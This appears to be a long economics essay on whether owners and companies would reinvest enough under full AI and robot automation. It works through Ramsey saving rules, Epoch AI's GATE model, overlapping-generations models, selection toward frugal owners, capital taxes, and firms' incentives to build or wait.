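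A real economy would escape the paradox because limits on land, energy or materials would eventually stop it from earning 60%. Once expansion has an end, a best plan exists again. For someone with a low θ, that plan is to invest almost everything for a long time and consume mostly near the end of the expansion. The saving rate would then depend on how far away the limits are, which is not in the simple formula.

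### What GATE's planner chooses

GATE models a more detailed economy run by a Ramsey planner. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings. More computing power makes it possible to automate more tasks. The planner chooses this division, and therefore the saving rate, to maximize a representative household's wellbeing over time. By default, θ is 1.45 and the discount rate is 5%.

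Epoch AI took the 5% from the rates governments use to discount future consumption. Those rates usually include an allowance for future people being richer, which GATE also makes separately through θ, so 5% is probably too high as a measure of impatience. But the discount rate has little effect on saving when returns are high. Once all work in GATE is automated, output becomes roughly proportional to capital, as on the island. At a return of 60%, the simple formula then gives a saving rate of 63% with the default preferences, and 68% if the discount rate is 0.5%, the median among the surveyed experts.

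The planner also has to pay for speed. If I is the yearly addition to capital and K the existing stock, the cost is

I + aI²/(2K)

where a is one year by default. Adding machines at a rate of half the existing stock per year costs 25% more than the machines themselves, and adding them at a rate equal to the whole stock costs 50% more. This is a crude substitute for the shortages of machine tools that Binder models industry by industry, and it leads the planner to spread investment out over time.

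Even so, the planner invests heavily before automation is complete. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, reports that the default planner immediately assigns about 20% of world output to AI. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Gross world saving for all purposes is about 27% of output. To invest this much in AI, the planner would have to divert most of that saving from houses, roads and ordinary factories, or cut consumption substantially.

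The planner spends so much because automating the world's work a few years sooner would be worth a great deal. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. Yet the largest AI project that Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate, was a $500 billion commitment.

Potlogea and Ho tried to close this gap. They first assumed that investors capture only part of the benefits of their research, which barely changed the result. They then added an even chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, AI investment still came to about 15% of world output. They suggest other explanations, such as fear of regulation or punitive taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and conformism among investors, but do not settle on one. Epoch AI itself called the initial 20% unrealistic and pointed out that in GATE, software can replace workers without anyone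 having to build robots.

Even investors with exactly a Ramsey planner's preferences would have invested little in 2025 if they doubted that AI could take over most work, so this gap doesn't show that real people save much less than the planner would. Full automation would remove that doubt, since anyone could see robots paying for themselves. The fear of taxes or seizure would remain, and might well grow.

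A more basic limitation is that GATE has only one household. The planner counts the output of automated work as a gain to everyone, regardless of who owns the machines or who has lost a wage. The model also has no prices or interest rates through which separate owners could respond to one another. Epoch AI's guide to the model says that the results depend on the model's assumptions and that the broad patterns are more reliable than the numbers. The relevant pattern here is that a planner with ordinary preferences, facing very large returns, chooses to invest a far greater share of output than people do now.

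### Returns that nobody has experienced

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Ramsey's rule for its illustration, but Binder writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving for the transition. Binder also finds it unclear how to choose θ and ρ, or whether the framework fits a rapidly changing economy at all, and therefore tries a range of saving rates instead of deriving one.

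There is a good case for this caution. The studies of θ observe people whose consumption changes by a few percent a year. If consumption grew at a rate of 0.33, it would increase tenfold in seven years and a hundredfold in fourteen. With a θ of 1.5, an extra unit of consumption would be worth 3% of its initial value after seven years and 0.1% after fourteen. These figures depend on θ staying the same as consumption rises to a hundred times today's level. Economists assume this mainly because it keeps the mathematics simple. If people ran out of things they wanted well before consumption reached that level, the formula would be of little use.

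Specialists do not treat the simple Ramsey rule as a complete guide, even in familiar conditions. Drupp and colleagues found that most of the experts they surveyed did not follow it when recommending discount rates.

The model still rules out some common guesses. Saving would be unlikely to stay at today's level, because owners would have to be very afraid or far less willing to postpone consumption than the evidence suggests. At a return of 60% and a discount rate of 2%, a net saving rate of 5% would imply a θ of about 19. A high return alone also would not lead owners to reinvest nearly everything. They would do so only if θ were close to 1 or if they wanted capital for something other than the consumption it will provide, such as status or power.

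### New things to buy

Binder expects that valuable new consumer goods would reduce saving. Trammell made a related point in an interview with Epoch AI, imagining a society whose only consumer good is horses. Ten horses are better than five, but no number of horses is as good as what a middle-class American can buy. Extra units become less valuable when people can only get more of the same goods, but new kinds of goods make additional consumption valuable again. Trammell was discussing how much consumption people would give up for safety, and concluded that good enough products could make them less willing to give up any. Such products might also make people less willing to give up consumption to build factories.

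For saving, though, the timing of the new goods is crucial. If they are going to arrive later, they are a reason to save, because the owner will have better uses for the money then. Suppose inventions raise the value of an extra unit of consumption by a rate of 5% a year, at any given level of consumption. Ramsey's rule becomes

g = (r − ρ + 0.05)/θ

which has the same effect as reducing the discount rate by five percentage points. With a return of 60%, a discount rate of 10% and a θ of 1.5, the saving rate increases from 56% to 61%. If the improvement happens all at once and lasts, consumption becomes more valuable both now and later by the same proportion, and saving does not change.

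Binder's prediction holds if the best goods are on sale early and owners can't put off buying them. Trammell mentions pills that make people immortal. A seventy-year-old would buy such a pill before buying a share in any factory, because they couldn't use the factory's profits after they died. If the pill were still ten years away, the same person would have a strong reason to invest to afford it. Once people had taken it, they might discount the future less because they would expect to live much longer.

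New goods could also reduce saving for a reason outside the model. Some very rich people probably save a good deal because they can't think of anything else to do with their money. If robots made custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care widely available, as Binder expects, these people would spend some of that money. How much this matters depends on what owners want to own, and economists know very little about that.

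### Patient owners end up with most of the capital

Ramsey's model has a single decision-maker, so it also leaves out the differences between owners. Binder thinks companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to stay competitive, so a rate of one half is arguably conservative. Some of this pressure comes from deliberate rivalry, but the average saving rate would tend to rise even if no owners were trying to outdo each other.

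Suppose owners with a θ of 1 hold half of all capital, owners with a θ of 2 hold the other half, and everyone has a discount rate of 10% and a return of 60%. The first group saves 83% of its income and the second 42%, so the average is about 63%. The first group's capital grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and the second group's at 0.25. After five years the first group owns 78% of the capital, and after ten years 92%. By then the average saving rate has risen to 80% because more of the income goes to the first group, even though each group still saves the same share of its income.

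At today's returns, wealth takes generations to shift toward the owners who save the most, and heirs have time to squander what their parents built. At a return of 60%, the shift would happen within a decade, so the preferences of the typical owner at the start would be a poor guide to later saving. Taxes on large fortunes would slow the shift, as would gifts of capital to people who spend more.

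## Would moving income from workers to owners raise or lower saving?

Capital can gradually shift to patient owners only if they live long enough or leave it to people who are equally patient. This is not an issue in the Ramsey model, because its decision-maker lives forever, but real owners die and their capital passes to other people.

Automation also changes who receives the income. When a dollar moves from wages to profits, total saving changes by the difference between what the owner saves out of that dollar and what the worker would have saved. Economists have argued for both a rise and a fall. Saving falls if most owners are retired people living off their wealth, but rises if most are rich people who already have more than they want to spend.

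### Who buys the factories when their owners retire?

The argument that saving falls comes from overlapping-generations models. In the simplest kind, people live for two periods. They work while they are young, consume part of their wages and invest the rest. When they are old, they consume everything they have. Nobody leaves an inheritance, so all investment comes out of the wages of the young.

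A high return on capital is not enough to keep such an economy growing. Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *Finite Lifetimes and Growth*, proved that growth eventually stops if the economy makes a single good and has no increasing returns to scale. For growth to continue, each generation would have to buy a larger capital stock than the last, and its wages would be too low to do so. Gasteiger and Prettner (2022), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, found the same when they added robots. Automation keeps the return on capital from falling, which would let an immortal household grow richer forever, but it also holds down wages, which are the only source of funds for investment in their model.

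Growth can still continue if the price of capital goods falls so quickly that the young can buy more and more of them. This looks doubtful under full automation, since competition would push wages down along with the price of the robots that do the same work. Governments can also give the young more money to invest, and Jones and Manuelli showed that this can restore growth even if an income tax pays for it.

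### How better robots can shrink an economy

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) worked out in *Robots* what happens to each generation when robots improve. Their model economy has two ways to make the same good. Workers can make it with ordinary machines, whose owners receive a share ε of the proceeds. Robots can also make it alone, and each unit of capital in robots produces z units of output over a generation. All capital wears out within a generation.

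Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so in equilibrium a unit of ordinary machinery must also earn z. When robots improve, investors move capital out of ordinary machines until the few that remain earn as much as the robots do. Workers are left with less equipment, and the wage falls. With one unit of labour, it is

w = (1 − ε)(ε/z)^(ε/(1 − ε))

If ε is a third, doubling z cuts the wage by 29%.

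Suppose young people earn $100, save 30% of it, and expect to get back $2 for each dollar they invest. Robots then become twice as productive. The last column of the table adds a government transfer.

| | Before | When robots improve | Later generations | Later generations, with a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $100 | $71 | $71 | $71, plus a grant of $29 |
| Saving by the young | $30 | $21 | $21 | $30 |
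| What retirees can spend | $60 | $120 | $85 | $91 |
| Total output | $160 | $191 | $156 | $191 |

Output jumps at first because the last generation's savings are now invested in better robots. But the young earn lower wages and save less, so the next generation has 29% less capital. Output ends up slightly lower than before the robots improved, and gross saving falls from 19% to 14% of output.

The only winners are the people who earned the old wage and retired on the new return. Everyone born later has less when young and more when old. In this model people have a θ of 1, so they save a fixed share s of their wages regardless of the return. Leaving out constants, their lifetime wellbeing is ln w + s ln z. A better robot lowers the first term in proportion to ε/(1 − ε) and raises the second in proportion to s. Later generations therefore lose if

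ε/(1 − ε) > s

If ε is one third, they lose unless people save more than half their wages. At a saving rate of 30%, the loss is as bad as consuming 13% less at every age.

The transfer prevents this. The government taxes retirees' capital income and gives the young what they lost in wages. The young save $30 again, capital stays at its old level, and retirees still have $91 after tax, one and a half times what they had before the improvement. The tax takes about a third of retirees' capital income in this example. In a simulation by Sachs and colleagues with two goods and different numbers, the rate was about 70%. The tax does not discourage saving here because θ is assumed to be 1. If θ were above 1, people who expected to pay the tax would save more for retirement.

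The harm comes from investors taking machines away from workers. Once no machines are left to take, further improvements in robots no longer reduce workers' wages. Everyone then gains from the higher return on savings, although the economy still does not grow.

Growth can return if people want something that only other people can provide, such as live music. Sachs and colleagues assume that everyone spends a fixed share of their budget on it. As robots produce more of everything else, the price of a concert rises, and musicians earn and save more. With the simulation's parameters, capital grows from one generation to the next if each unit yields more than about 7.6 units, which over 30 years is a return of only 7% a year. Below this threshold the economy contracts until some musicians return to factory work, and it can alternate between the two states for generations. In one run, the first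 improvements in robots make people worse off and a later one starts lasting growth. Under full automation, this growth would require audiences to keep paying for human musicians when machines could play equally well.

### Retirement is a long way off when capital doubles every two years

In these models, people decide only once in their lives how much to save. But at a return of 60% a year, a fifty-year-old owner has time to reinvest a great deal before drawing down any wealth.

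Ramsey's rule can be adapted to someone who will die in T years and wants to leave nothing. Each year that person consumes the following fraction of their capital, where k is the fraction an immortal owner would consume:

consumption/capital = k/(1 − e^(−kT))

With a return of 60% and a discount rate of 2%, owners would save these shares of their income:

| Years left to live | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
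| 30 | 93% | 64% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 5 | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | 15% | −2% |

Even completely selfish owners would reinvest most of their income until a few years before death. An economy with a normal mix of ages would therefore grow very fast for the first decades of full automation, with or without savings from wages.

Retired owners also cannot consume their factories directly. If they all tried to sell and no young people could afford to buy, the price of factories would collapse, but the factories would remain. As a group, the owners could consume all output and stop replacing worn-out machines. Capital would then shrink by perhaps 10% a year, which is slow compared with its earlier growth, and heirs or the state would get whatever the owners had not consumed.

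### What rich households do with their money

The assumption that old people run down their wealth also fits the rich badly. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, found little sign that elderly Americans spend more than their income. They mainly studied people of working age, using three household surveys. The survey with the best coverage of the rich recorded the same families' wealth in 1983 and 1989. Dividing the increase in a family's wealth by its income over those years gives its saving rate. The median rate was 1% in the bottom fifth of the income distribution, 24% in the top fifth, 37% in the top 5% and 51% in the top 1%, although the last figure comes from fewer than a hundred families.

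Some of those families may have saved more only because they were having a few good years. Dynan and colleagues therefore also ranked households by signs of lasting income, such as education and earnings in other years, and the rich still saved more.

A bigger problem is that these rates include capital gains. In a second survey, where the economists could exclude most of these gains, the top fifth saved only 14% of its income, against 1% for the bottom fifth. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States*, which uses more recent data, similarly attributes over 80% of saving by the wealthiest tenth to capital gains.

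Such gains count as reinvestment only if they come from profits that the company has kept and invested. If a company earns $10 a share and spends it on building a factory, the share should gain about $10, and its owner has saved that amount without doing anything. If the share gains $10 because other investors have become more optimistic, the gain doesn't reflect any new investment. Household surveys do not separate these two kinds of gain well.

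*Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025) compares the wealth of people aged 48 to 62, including pensions and Social Security, with their estimated lifetime earnings. Wealth was about a quarter of lifetime earnings for the bottom 60% of earners and slightly more than lifetime earnings for the top 2%. Removing unrealised capital gains reduced the top figure to 0.71, still more than three times the figure for the lower groups. Other researchers have found that saving rates are about the same for rich and poor, notably in Norway, where the rich pull ahead only because their assets gain value. Llanes and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because the Norwegian study ranks families by wealth instead of earnings, which puts retirees and young heirs among the rich. Their case seems persuasive for people who become rich by earning a lot. But in an automated economy,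 nearly everyone who is rich will be an heir or an early investor, so the Norwegian ranking may be more relevant.

Suppose $30 of every $100 of income moves from people who save 5% to owners. If the owners save 14%, as the top fifth did when capital gains are excluded, total saving rises by less than $3. If they save 51%, it rises by about $14. These figures leave out the effect of higher returns, which could change the owners' behaviour much more than the shift in income does.

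Concentrating income at the top may not raise total saving. Income became more concentrated in the United States during the 1980s and early 1990s, yet Dynan and colleagues note that total saving did not rise, probably because other people borrowed. A Harvard Magazine article on research into a "saving glut of the rich" reports that top earners save 10 to 20 percentage points more of their income than the bottom 90% of people born around the same time, and that the bottom 90% have been running down their savings. If the rich lend to households that spend the money on holidays, that saving does not pay for new factories. The rich would lend less to households if robots could earn 60%, since few households could afford to borrow at a rate that competes with that.

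### Wealth that nobody plans to spend

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, simulated households that save for retirement and for emergencies. Even when these households did not discount the future at all, they accumulated far less wealth than the richest 1% of Americans actually had. The rich also seldom turn their wealth into annuities, which pay an income for life and leave nothing to heirs. Households over 65 had about 55% of their wealth in that form on average, counting their homes, while the richest 1% had 10%.

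Wanting to leave money to children does not seem to explain it either. Only 2% of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save. When researchers spent three hours asking eight wealthy people about saving, none of them mentioned inheritance. Rich old people without children were no more likely than those with children to say they spent more than their income.

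Carroll concludes that the very rich value wealth itself, or something that comes with it, such as power or status. In a simple version of this idea, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c² to someone who consumes c over a lifetime, and an extra unit of unspent wealth is worth 1/(1 + w) to someone who keeps w. The value of an extra unit falls faster for consumption than for wealth, so people with more resources keep a larger share of them. A person with one unit of lifetime resources spends all of it. A person with 5 units consumes 2 and keeps 60%, while one with 109 units consumes 10 and keeps 91%. As resources grow without limit, the share kept approaches 100%.

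High returns would move more owners into this range. Someone with $1 billion and a return of 60% would have to consume over $1.6 million a day to stop getting richer. If Carroll is right, the Ramsey formula gives saving rates that are too low for such people, because it leaves out the pleasure of ownership.

But people who love wealth may not want to hold it in factories. Carroll points out that many of the things rich people are known for buying, such as art, estates and sports teams, are assets. Buying an old painting uses up no steel, and its effect on investment depends on what the seller does with the money. A new palace takes steel to build and then does nothing to help build more robots. Owners who compete over the size of their fortunes would have the strongest reason to put everything into machines, since machines would make those fortunes grow fastest.

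### Persistent savers come to own nearly everything

Patience is only one reason some owners' capital might outgrow everyone else's. Trammell argues that once almost all income comes from capital, any lasting difference in saving rates has the same effect, whatever causes it.

Suppose a frugal group saves 90% of its income and starts with a tenth of all capital. Everyone else saves 50%, and both groups earn a 60% return. The frugal group's capital grows at a rate of 0.54 a year and everyone else's at 0.30. The frugal group starts with a ninth of what the others have, so it catches up after ln(9)/0.24, or about nine, years.

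| Years | Frugal group's share of capital | Average saving rate | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% | 2.1 years |
| 5 | 27% | 61% | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 55% | 72% | 1.6 years |
| 15 | 80% | 82% | 1.4 years |
| 20 | 93% | 87% | 1.3 years |

At a return of 5%, the same groups would take 110 years to hold equal amounts of capital. In both cases, the economy would be 28 times larger by then. Selection takes about five doublings of the economy to raise a small frugal group's share to half of all capital, however long each doubling takes. If land or minerals begin to limit growth before then, the return will fall and the frugal group's share will rise more slowly.

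They also have to remain thrifty. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) includes random "dissipation shocks" in which a household loses its entire fortune. In a milder version that fits the example, a share p of the frugal group's capital passes each year to people who save only 50%, such as careless heirs. The frugal group's share of all capital then settles at 1 − p/0.24, where 0.24 is the gap between the two groups' growth rates. If p is 3%, which is roughly one careless heir per generation, the frugal group ends up with 88% of the capital and the average saving rate is 85%. This result depends on a high return. At a return of 5%, the gap is only 0.02, so the frugal group would lose capital to careless heirs faster than it gained on everyone else, and its share would shrink toward zero.

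Owners may also limit what their heirs can spend. Trammell expects more families to use trusts that pay descendants an income but don't let them spend the capital, because in a world without wages a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

The winners would also have to handle risk well. If an investment is equally likely to double or halve each year, someone who always puts everything into it typically ends up where they started, because one doubling cancels one halving. Someone who keeps half their wealth in cash and rebalances every year typically gains about 6% a year. That split follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. If everyone has the same saving rate and the same opportunities, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the end.

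### When the rich also earn more on their capital

The rich tend to earn higher returns than other owners, though the analysis so far has assumed that all owners earn the same. *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States* finds that 45% of gains go to the richest 1%, and that richer people earn higher returns on housing and own businesses that sell for more relative to their profits. Trammell adds that small investors cannot buy into most private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

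Automation may itself raise the return on wealth. In the basic model of Moll and colleagues, the return in the long run exceeds the discount rate by

p × θ × capital's share of income

where p is now the yearly chance of losing a fortune. People have to keep building new fortunes to replace lost ones, and they do so only if the return is high enough. With a p of 3% and a θ of 1.5, doubling capital's share from 20% to 40% raises this premium from 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. That is a small change next to a return of 60%, because in this model human workers are still scarce.

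A more detailed version of the model separates safe bonds from risky business capital. In this version, automation widens the gap between their returns, and investors can borrow at the lower rate to buy capital that earns the higher one. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose between 1980 and 2007, even though the return on government debt fell.

Unequal returns would strengthen selection. If small savers could only use bank deposits paying 20% while large investors earned 60%, and both groups saved half their income, the large investors' wealth would grow three times as fast. The deposits would still fund factories that earn 60%, but the other 40 percentage points would go to the owners of the bank and the firms it lent to. Whether total reinvestment rose would again depend on how much those owners saved.

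### Taxes

The effect of a tax depends on who pays it and on what the recipients do with the money. The island from the first section shows how much this can matter. It has $1,000 of capital and an income of $600, and its owners have a θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10%. The first-year results would be:

| Policy | Owners consume | Other people consume | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $267 | $0 | $333 |
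| 50% tax on capital income, recipients consume it all | $167 | $300 | $133 |
| 50% tax on capital income, the state reinvests it all | $167 | $0 | $433 |
| Tax on consumption that doubles prices, recipients consume it all | $133 | $133 | $333 |

In the second row, output takes over five years to double instead of two. The third row has the same tax but more investment than with no tax. The transfer to the young in Sachs and colleagues' model also works because the recipients save. Heijdra and Mierau (2009) found a similar pattern in a model with more realistic lifetimes. In their model, moving tax revenue from people running down their wealth to people building it up can raise growth, while spending it on government consumption lowers growth.

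The consumption tax leaves investment unchanged. Owners spend the same amount as before, but half of it buys goods for other people. Trammell notes that a flat tax gives them no reason to spend earlier or later if they expect the rate to stay the same. They will spend now if they expect it to rise, and wait if they expect a later government to repeal it. The tax would also raise little from the people Carroll describes, who consume very little relative to their wealth, and it would not stop capital from concentrating in a few hands. Trammell therefore favours progressive taxes on capital itself, but accepts that they would do more damage than they do today, because in an automated economy lower saving reduces the growth rate for as long as the tax lasts.

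Owners could also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns. If one country raises its tax and all new machines go to the other, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the taxing country after about eight years at a return of 5%, or about eight months at 60%. This would slow growth in the taxing country far more than in the world as a whole. A tax on land or minerals avoids the problem, but it cannot raise more than these resources earn, which Trammell puts at about 5% of world income.

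### Inheritances, foundations and forced spending

Taxes on inheritances would probably reduce saving less than taxes on living owners. Trammell cites an estimate that around half of the money people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died before spending. The effect would also vary with wealth. In Carroll's simple model, raising the tax on bequests from 40% to 80% leads someone with two units of lifetime resources to consume everything instead of leaving a quarter as a bequest. Someone with 100 units increases consumption only from 9.6 to 9.8 units.

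Accidental inheritances also weaken the argument that saving must fail when wages do. An owner who saves half of a 60% return for 30 years would multiply their capital about 8,000-fold, if growth could last that long. If they then spent 99% of it, their heirs would still start with 81 times as much as the owner did.

Philanthropy could raise or lower saving. Andrew Carnegie gave away over 90% of his fortune, and if future billionaires did the same for people without incomes, much of the money would be spent on consumption. Giving the money to a foundation can instead raise saving. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year. If its assets returned 60% a year, a foundation that spent only the minimum would save 92% of its income.

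Trammell suggests that governments could extend spending requirements to individuals and confiscate whatever they fail to spend. If the return on assets is 60%, the law would have to make the frugal group spend 30% of its assets every year to hold its saving rate to 50%. This would end the group's advantage, and the economy's average saving rate would stay at 50% instead of climbing toward 90%. Owners would look for purchases that count as spending but work like investment, such as research and development, an example Trammell gives.

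Confiscating the largest fortunes would interrupt selection more abruptly, since it would take from the people who had saved the most. If the state gave the factories to citizens who saved half their income, growth would slow. If it kept the factories and reinvested 90% of their earnings, as the frugal owners had, the economy would grow as fast as before.

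## Would companies profit enough to keep building factories?

Companies will probably do most of the building, whoever owns the capital. A family can decide to reinvest nine-tenths of its income, but somebody still has to find factories worth building, and managers judge each project separately. The 60% return in the island examples was an average for a whole economy, and a single machine can earn far more than that or lose money.

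### The return on one machine

Suppose a company buys a machine at a price P and rents it out for R a year. In that year the machine loses a fraction δ of its usefulness to wear, and the price of a new one falls by a fraction d. The return is

r = (R − δP − dP)/P = R/P − δ − d

A robot that earns 60% of its price, loses 15% to wear and loses 30% to cheaper successors therefore returns 15% a year.

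The 30% is a real loss even if the robot works as well as ever. Someone who paid $30,000 for it will soon compete with people who paid much less for the same robot and can charge less for its work. But the owner loses only if the robot's price falls relative to other prices. If food, houses and robots all became cheaper at the same rate, the owner could sell the robot and still buy as much as before.

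Managers often look at the payback period instead, which can mislead them. Dividing this robot's price by its first-year earnings gives 20 months. But if competition lowers the rent as fast as the price of new robots, earnings shrink by 45% a year, including the effect of wear. The robot then takes just over three years to pay for itself, and it earns only 1.33 times its price (0.60/0.45) over its whole life.

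The number of robots can also grow much faster than their owners' wealth. An owner who spends all the rent on new robots adds 60 a year for every 100 owned and loses 15 to wear, so the fleet grows 45% a year while its value grows 15%. The number of robots can therefore grow very quickly even if owners earn only a modest return.

### From $30 an hour to $2 an hour

Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock at $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks and earns almost nine times its price in a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a payback time of six months for a $100,000 robot.

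The figures below show how the return on Binder's robot changes as robots multiply and the price of their work falls. They include 15% wear and a 30% yearly fall in the price of new robots, but leave out electricity, computing and repairs.

| Price of an hour's work | Yearly earnings | Earnings as a share of the robot's price | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30.00 | $262,800 | 876% | 831% |
| $10.00 | $87,600 | 292% | 247% |
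| $5.00 | $43,800 | 146% | 101% |
| $2.05 | $18,000 | 60% | 15% |
| $1.54 | $13,500 | 45% | 0% |

The robot that pays for itself in six weeks returns 15% once the price of its work has dropped by 93%. A drop that large is plausible, because Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of today's wage, or $2.40 an hour in this example.

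The drop could take only a few years. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* projects that, if plants run around the clock, the number of robots will pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. Since one robot can work as many hours as four full-time employees, 20 million of them could supply the hours of roughly half the present American workforce. The build-out would also need a great deal of labour, and Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, so the price of work could hold up for a while. Still, a company that gets its first robots in year five could not count on $30 an hour for their work.

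Because robots build the robots, a fall in the price of their work also makes new robots cheaper. A $3,000 robot that rents for $3 an hour earns 876% of its price in a year of nonstop work, the same as a $30,000 robot that rents for $30 an hour. The return falls only when work becomes cheaper relative to the machines that do it. If robots went on costing $30,000, for example, falling prices for their work would eventually end the expansion. How far the return can fall depends on how much labour, energy and equipment it takes to build a robot.

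In von Neumann's model of an expanding economy, competition lowers returns only until prices settle where every industry in use earns the same return, which equals the maximum growth rate. With Binder's estimates, competition would lower the return on a robot from over 800% to roughly 45–80%, as long as ore, energy and buyers do not run short.

### Reasons to wait

A company that buys a robot today instead of a year from now gains a year's rent. But it gives up the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere, which depends partly on interest rates, and the robot loses value through wear and falling robot prices. With a required return of 10%, the robot in the example must earn at least 10 + 15 + 30 = 55% of its price in a year to justify buying it now. It earns 60%, so the company buys. If the managers expected prices to fall by 40%, they would wait.

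However, the more companies wait for cheaper robots, the more each loses by waiting, because robots stay scarce and their work stays expensive. The prospect of lower prices would hardly matter to buyers of the earliest robots. If a robot's work were worth $30 an hour around the clock, a company that waited a year to get its robot for free would save $30,000 but give up $262,800.

Investments that nobody can undo give managers another reason for delay. Imagine a robot factory that costs $100 million and has no other use. It would earn $15 million in the first year. By then the company will know whether the market is strong, making the factory worth $180 million, or glutted, making it worth $40 million, and the two are equally likely. With a required return of 10%, building now is worth

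(15 + 110)/1.1 − 100 = $13.6 million

where 110 is the average of the two later values. That is a profit, but waiting is better. A company that waits builds only if the market turns out strong, which gives it an even chance of gaining $80 million a year from now. That chance is worth 0.5 × 80/1.1, or $36.4 million.

The advantage comes entirely from avoiding the bad outcome. If the company could sell an unwanted factory for the full $100 million, building now would be worth $40.9 million. But factories built for one purpose rarely sell that well. Denain and Rivière note that production of military equipment in the Second World War grew enormously for years, then dropped sharply as soon as demand disappeared.

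High early profits weaken this reason too. If the factory earns at least $40 million in its first year instead of $15 million, building now becomes the better choice. A return of 40% is extraordinary today, but it would be ordinary or even low in the first years of full automation. A company can also commit for a shorter time. For a machine that earns a steady income for 30 years, the income after year five makes up 72% of its value at a required return of 5%, but only 5% at a required return of 60%. Managers who expect high returns therefore lose little by choosing cheap equipment that lasts five years, and they have less to write off if the market collapses.

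### Reasons to build first

The calculations above apply only if the opportunity will still be there next year. If rivals build in the meantime, a latecomer's factory might be worth only $120 million in a strong market. Waiting would then be worth $9.1 million, less than the $13.6 million from building at once. Every company in the industry can reach this conclusion at the same time, and together they may build too much, even though each would have preferred to wait if the others had.

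Building early can also give a company a cost advantage through experience. If the cost of making a robot falls by 20% each time a manufacturer doubles the number it has ever made, a company that has made eight times as many robots as its rival can make each one for about half as much. This favours building early only if the company can keep what it learns. If rivals can hire its engineers or take its robots apart, they get the lower costs without paying for the expensive early models, so each company has a reason to let another go first.

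Scarce parts may give companies the strongest incentive to build. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers (the gearboxes in its joints). The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so a company that contracts for enough to build 100,000 humanoids takes a fifth of the annual supply of each. Its rivals then have to pay more or wait, however good their own robots are. The advantage would not last indefinitely, because precision reducers, unlike chips, can be made without clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

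Uncertainty itself can justify building more, because a company has to own the machines before a boom to profit fully from it. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model companies that choose next year's capital without knowing whether AI will suddenly become more productive. Suppose the chance of a jump is p, the jump multiplies productivity by b, and capital receives a share α of income. The best amount of capital is then larger than it would be with no chance of a jump, by a factor of

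[1 − p + p b^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Wachter and Wachter infer a b of about 2.7 from companies' investment plans and consider a 50% yearly chance of a boom. If α is a third, the factor is 1.78, so that chance would justify owning 78% more equipment before anyone knows whether the boom will come. The basic version of the model lets companies turn surplus machines back into money, so it leaves out the main reason for waiting. Companies whose equipment is easy to sell or repurpose should behave more as this result predicts, and companies with specialised plants more as the earlier one does.

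### When everybody builds

An investment that is profitable for each company can still reduce the industry's total profit. Trammell gives the example of a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another one earns more, but the extra water lowers the price that all the owners receive. If they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, their combined income falls, and the gains go to the people who drink the water.

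Suppose ten owners have equal shares of the market, and buyers need little extra water, so a 1% increase in supply lowers the price by 2%. If one owner expands by 10%, total supply rises by 1%. That owner's revenue rises by almost 8%, while each of the others loses about 2%. Total revenue falls by 1%, so a single owner of all the oases would never have dug the new one. Competition therefore speeds up building until a new machine no longer earns its required return. Most of the profit that companies lose along the way goes to customers as lower prices.

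Chinese manufacturers have repeatedly gone past that point. Solar panel makers built factories that could supply far more panels than the world was installing, and by 2024 several of the largest were losing money. Denain and Rivière see a similar pattern beginning in robotics. Chinese companies sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics does, with basic models at about $1,600. Suppliers of reducers accept low margins while investing aggressively, as solar and battery makers did before them. Even so, production of four-legged robots has been doubling every ten months and reached about 81,000 in 2025.

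Companies can expand fast for years despite thin profits, particularly where local governments and state banks keep weak ones alive. But owners who earn little have little to reinvest, so someone else has to keep supplying the money. A company that reinvests everything doubles in size in 1.2 years at a 60% return, but takes 14 years at 5%.

The comparison between solar and full automation is weaker for demand. A solar company sells into a market that grows regardless of what the company does. If all industries expanded together, surplus panels could power new smelters and surplus steel could go into new machine tools. Companies could still misjudge the proportions and build ten robot factories when there is only enough power for five. These losses would move investment from one industry to another, but they would not show that the economy as a whole had too much capital.

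### What the data-centre boom reveals about investors

Companies are already making a very large bet of this sort. Wachter and Wachter put the capital spending of the five US companies that build most AI infrastructure (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) at $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. They forecast $755 billion for 2026, equivalent to about 14% of all private fixed investment in the United States, although some of the money goes abroad.

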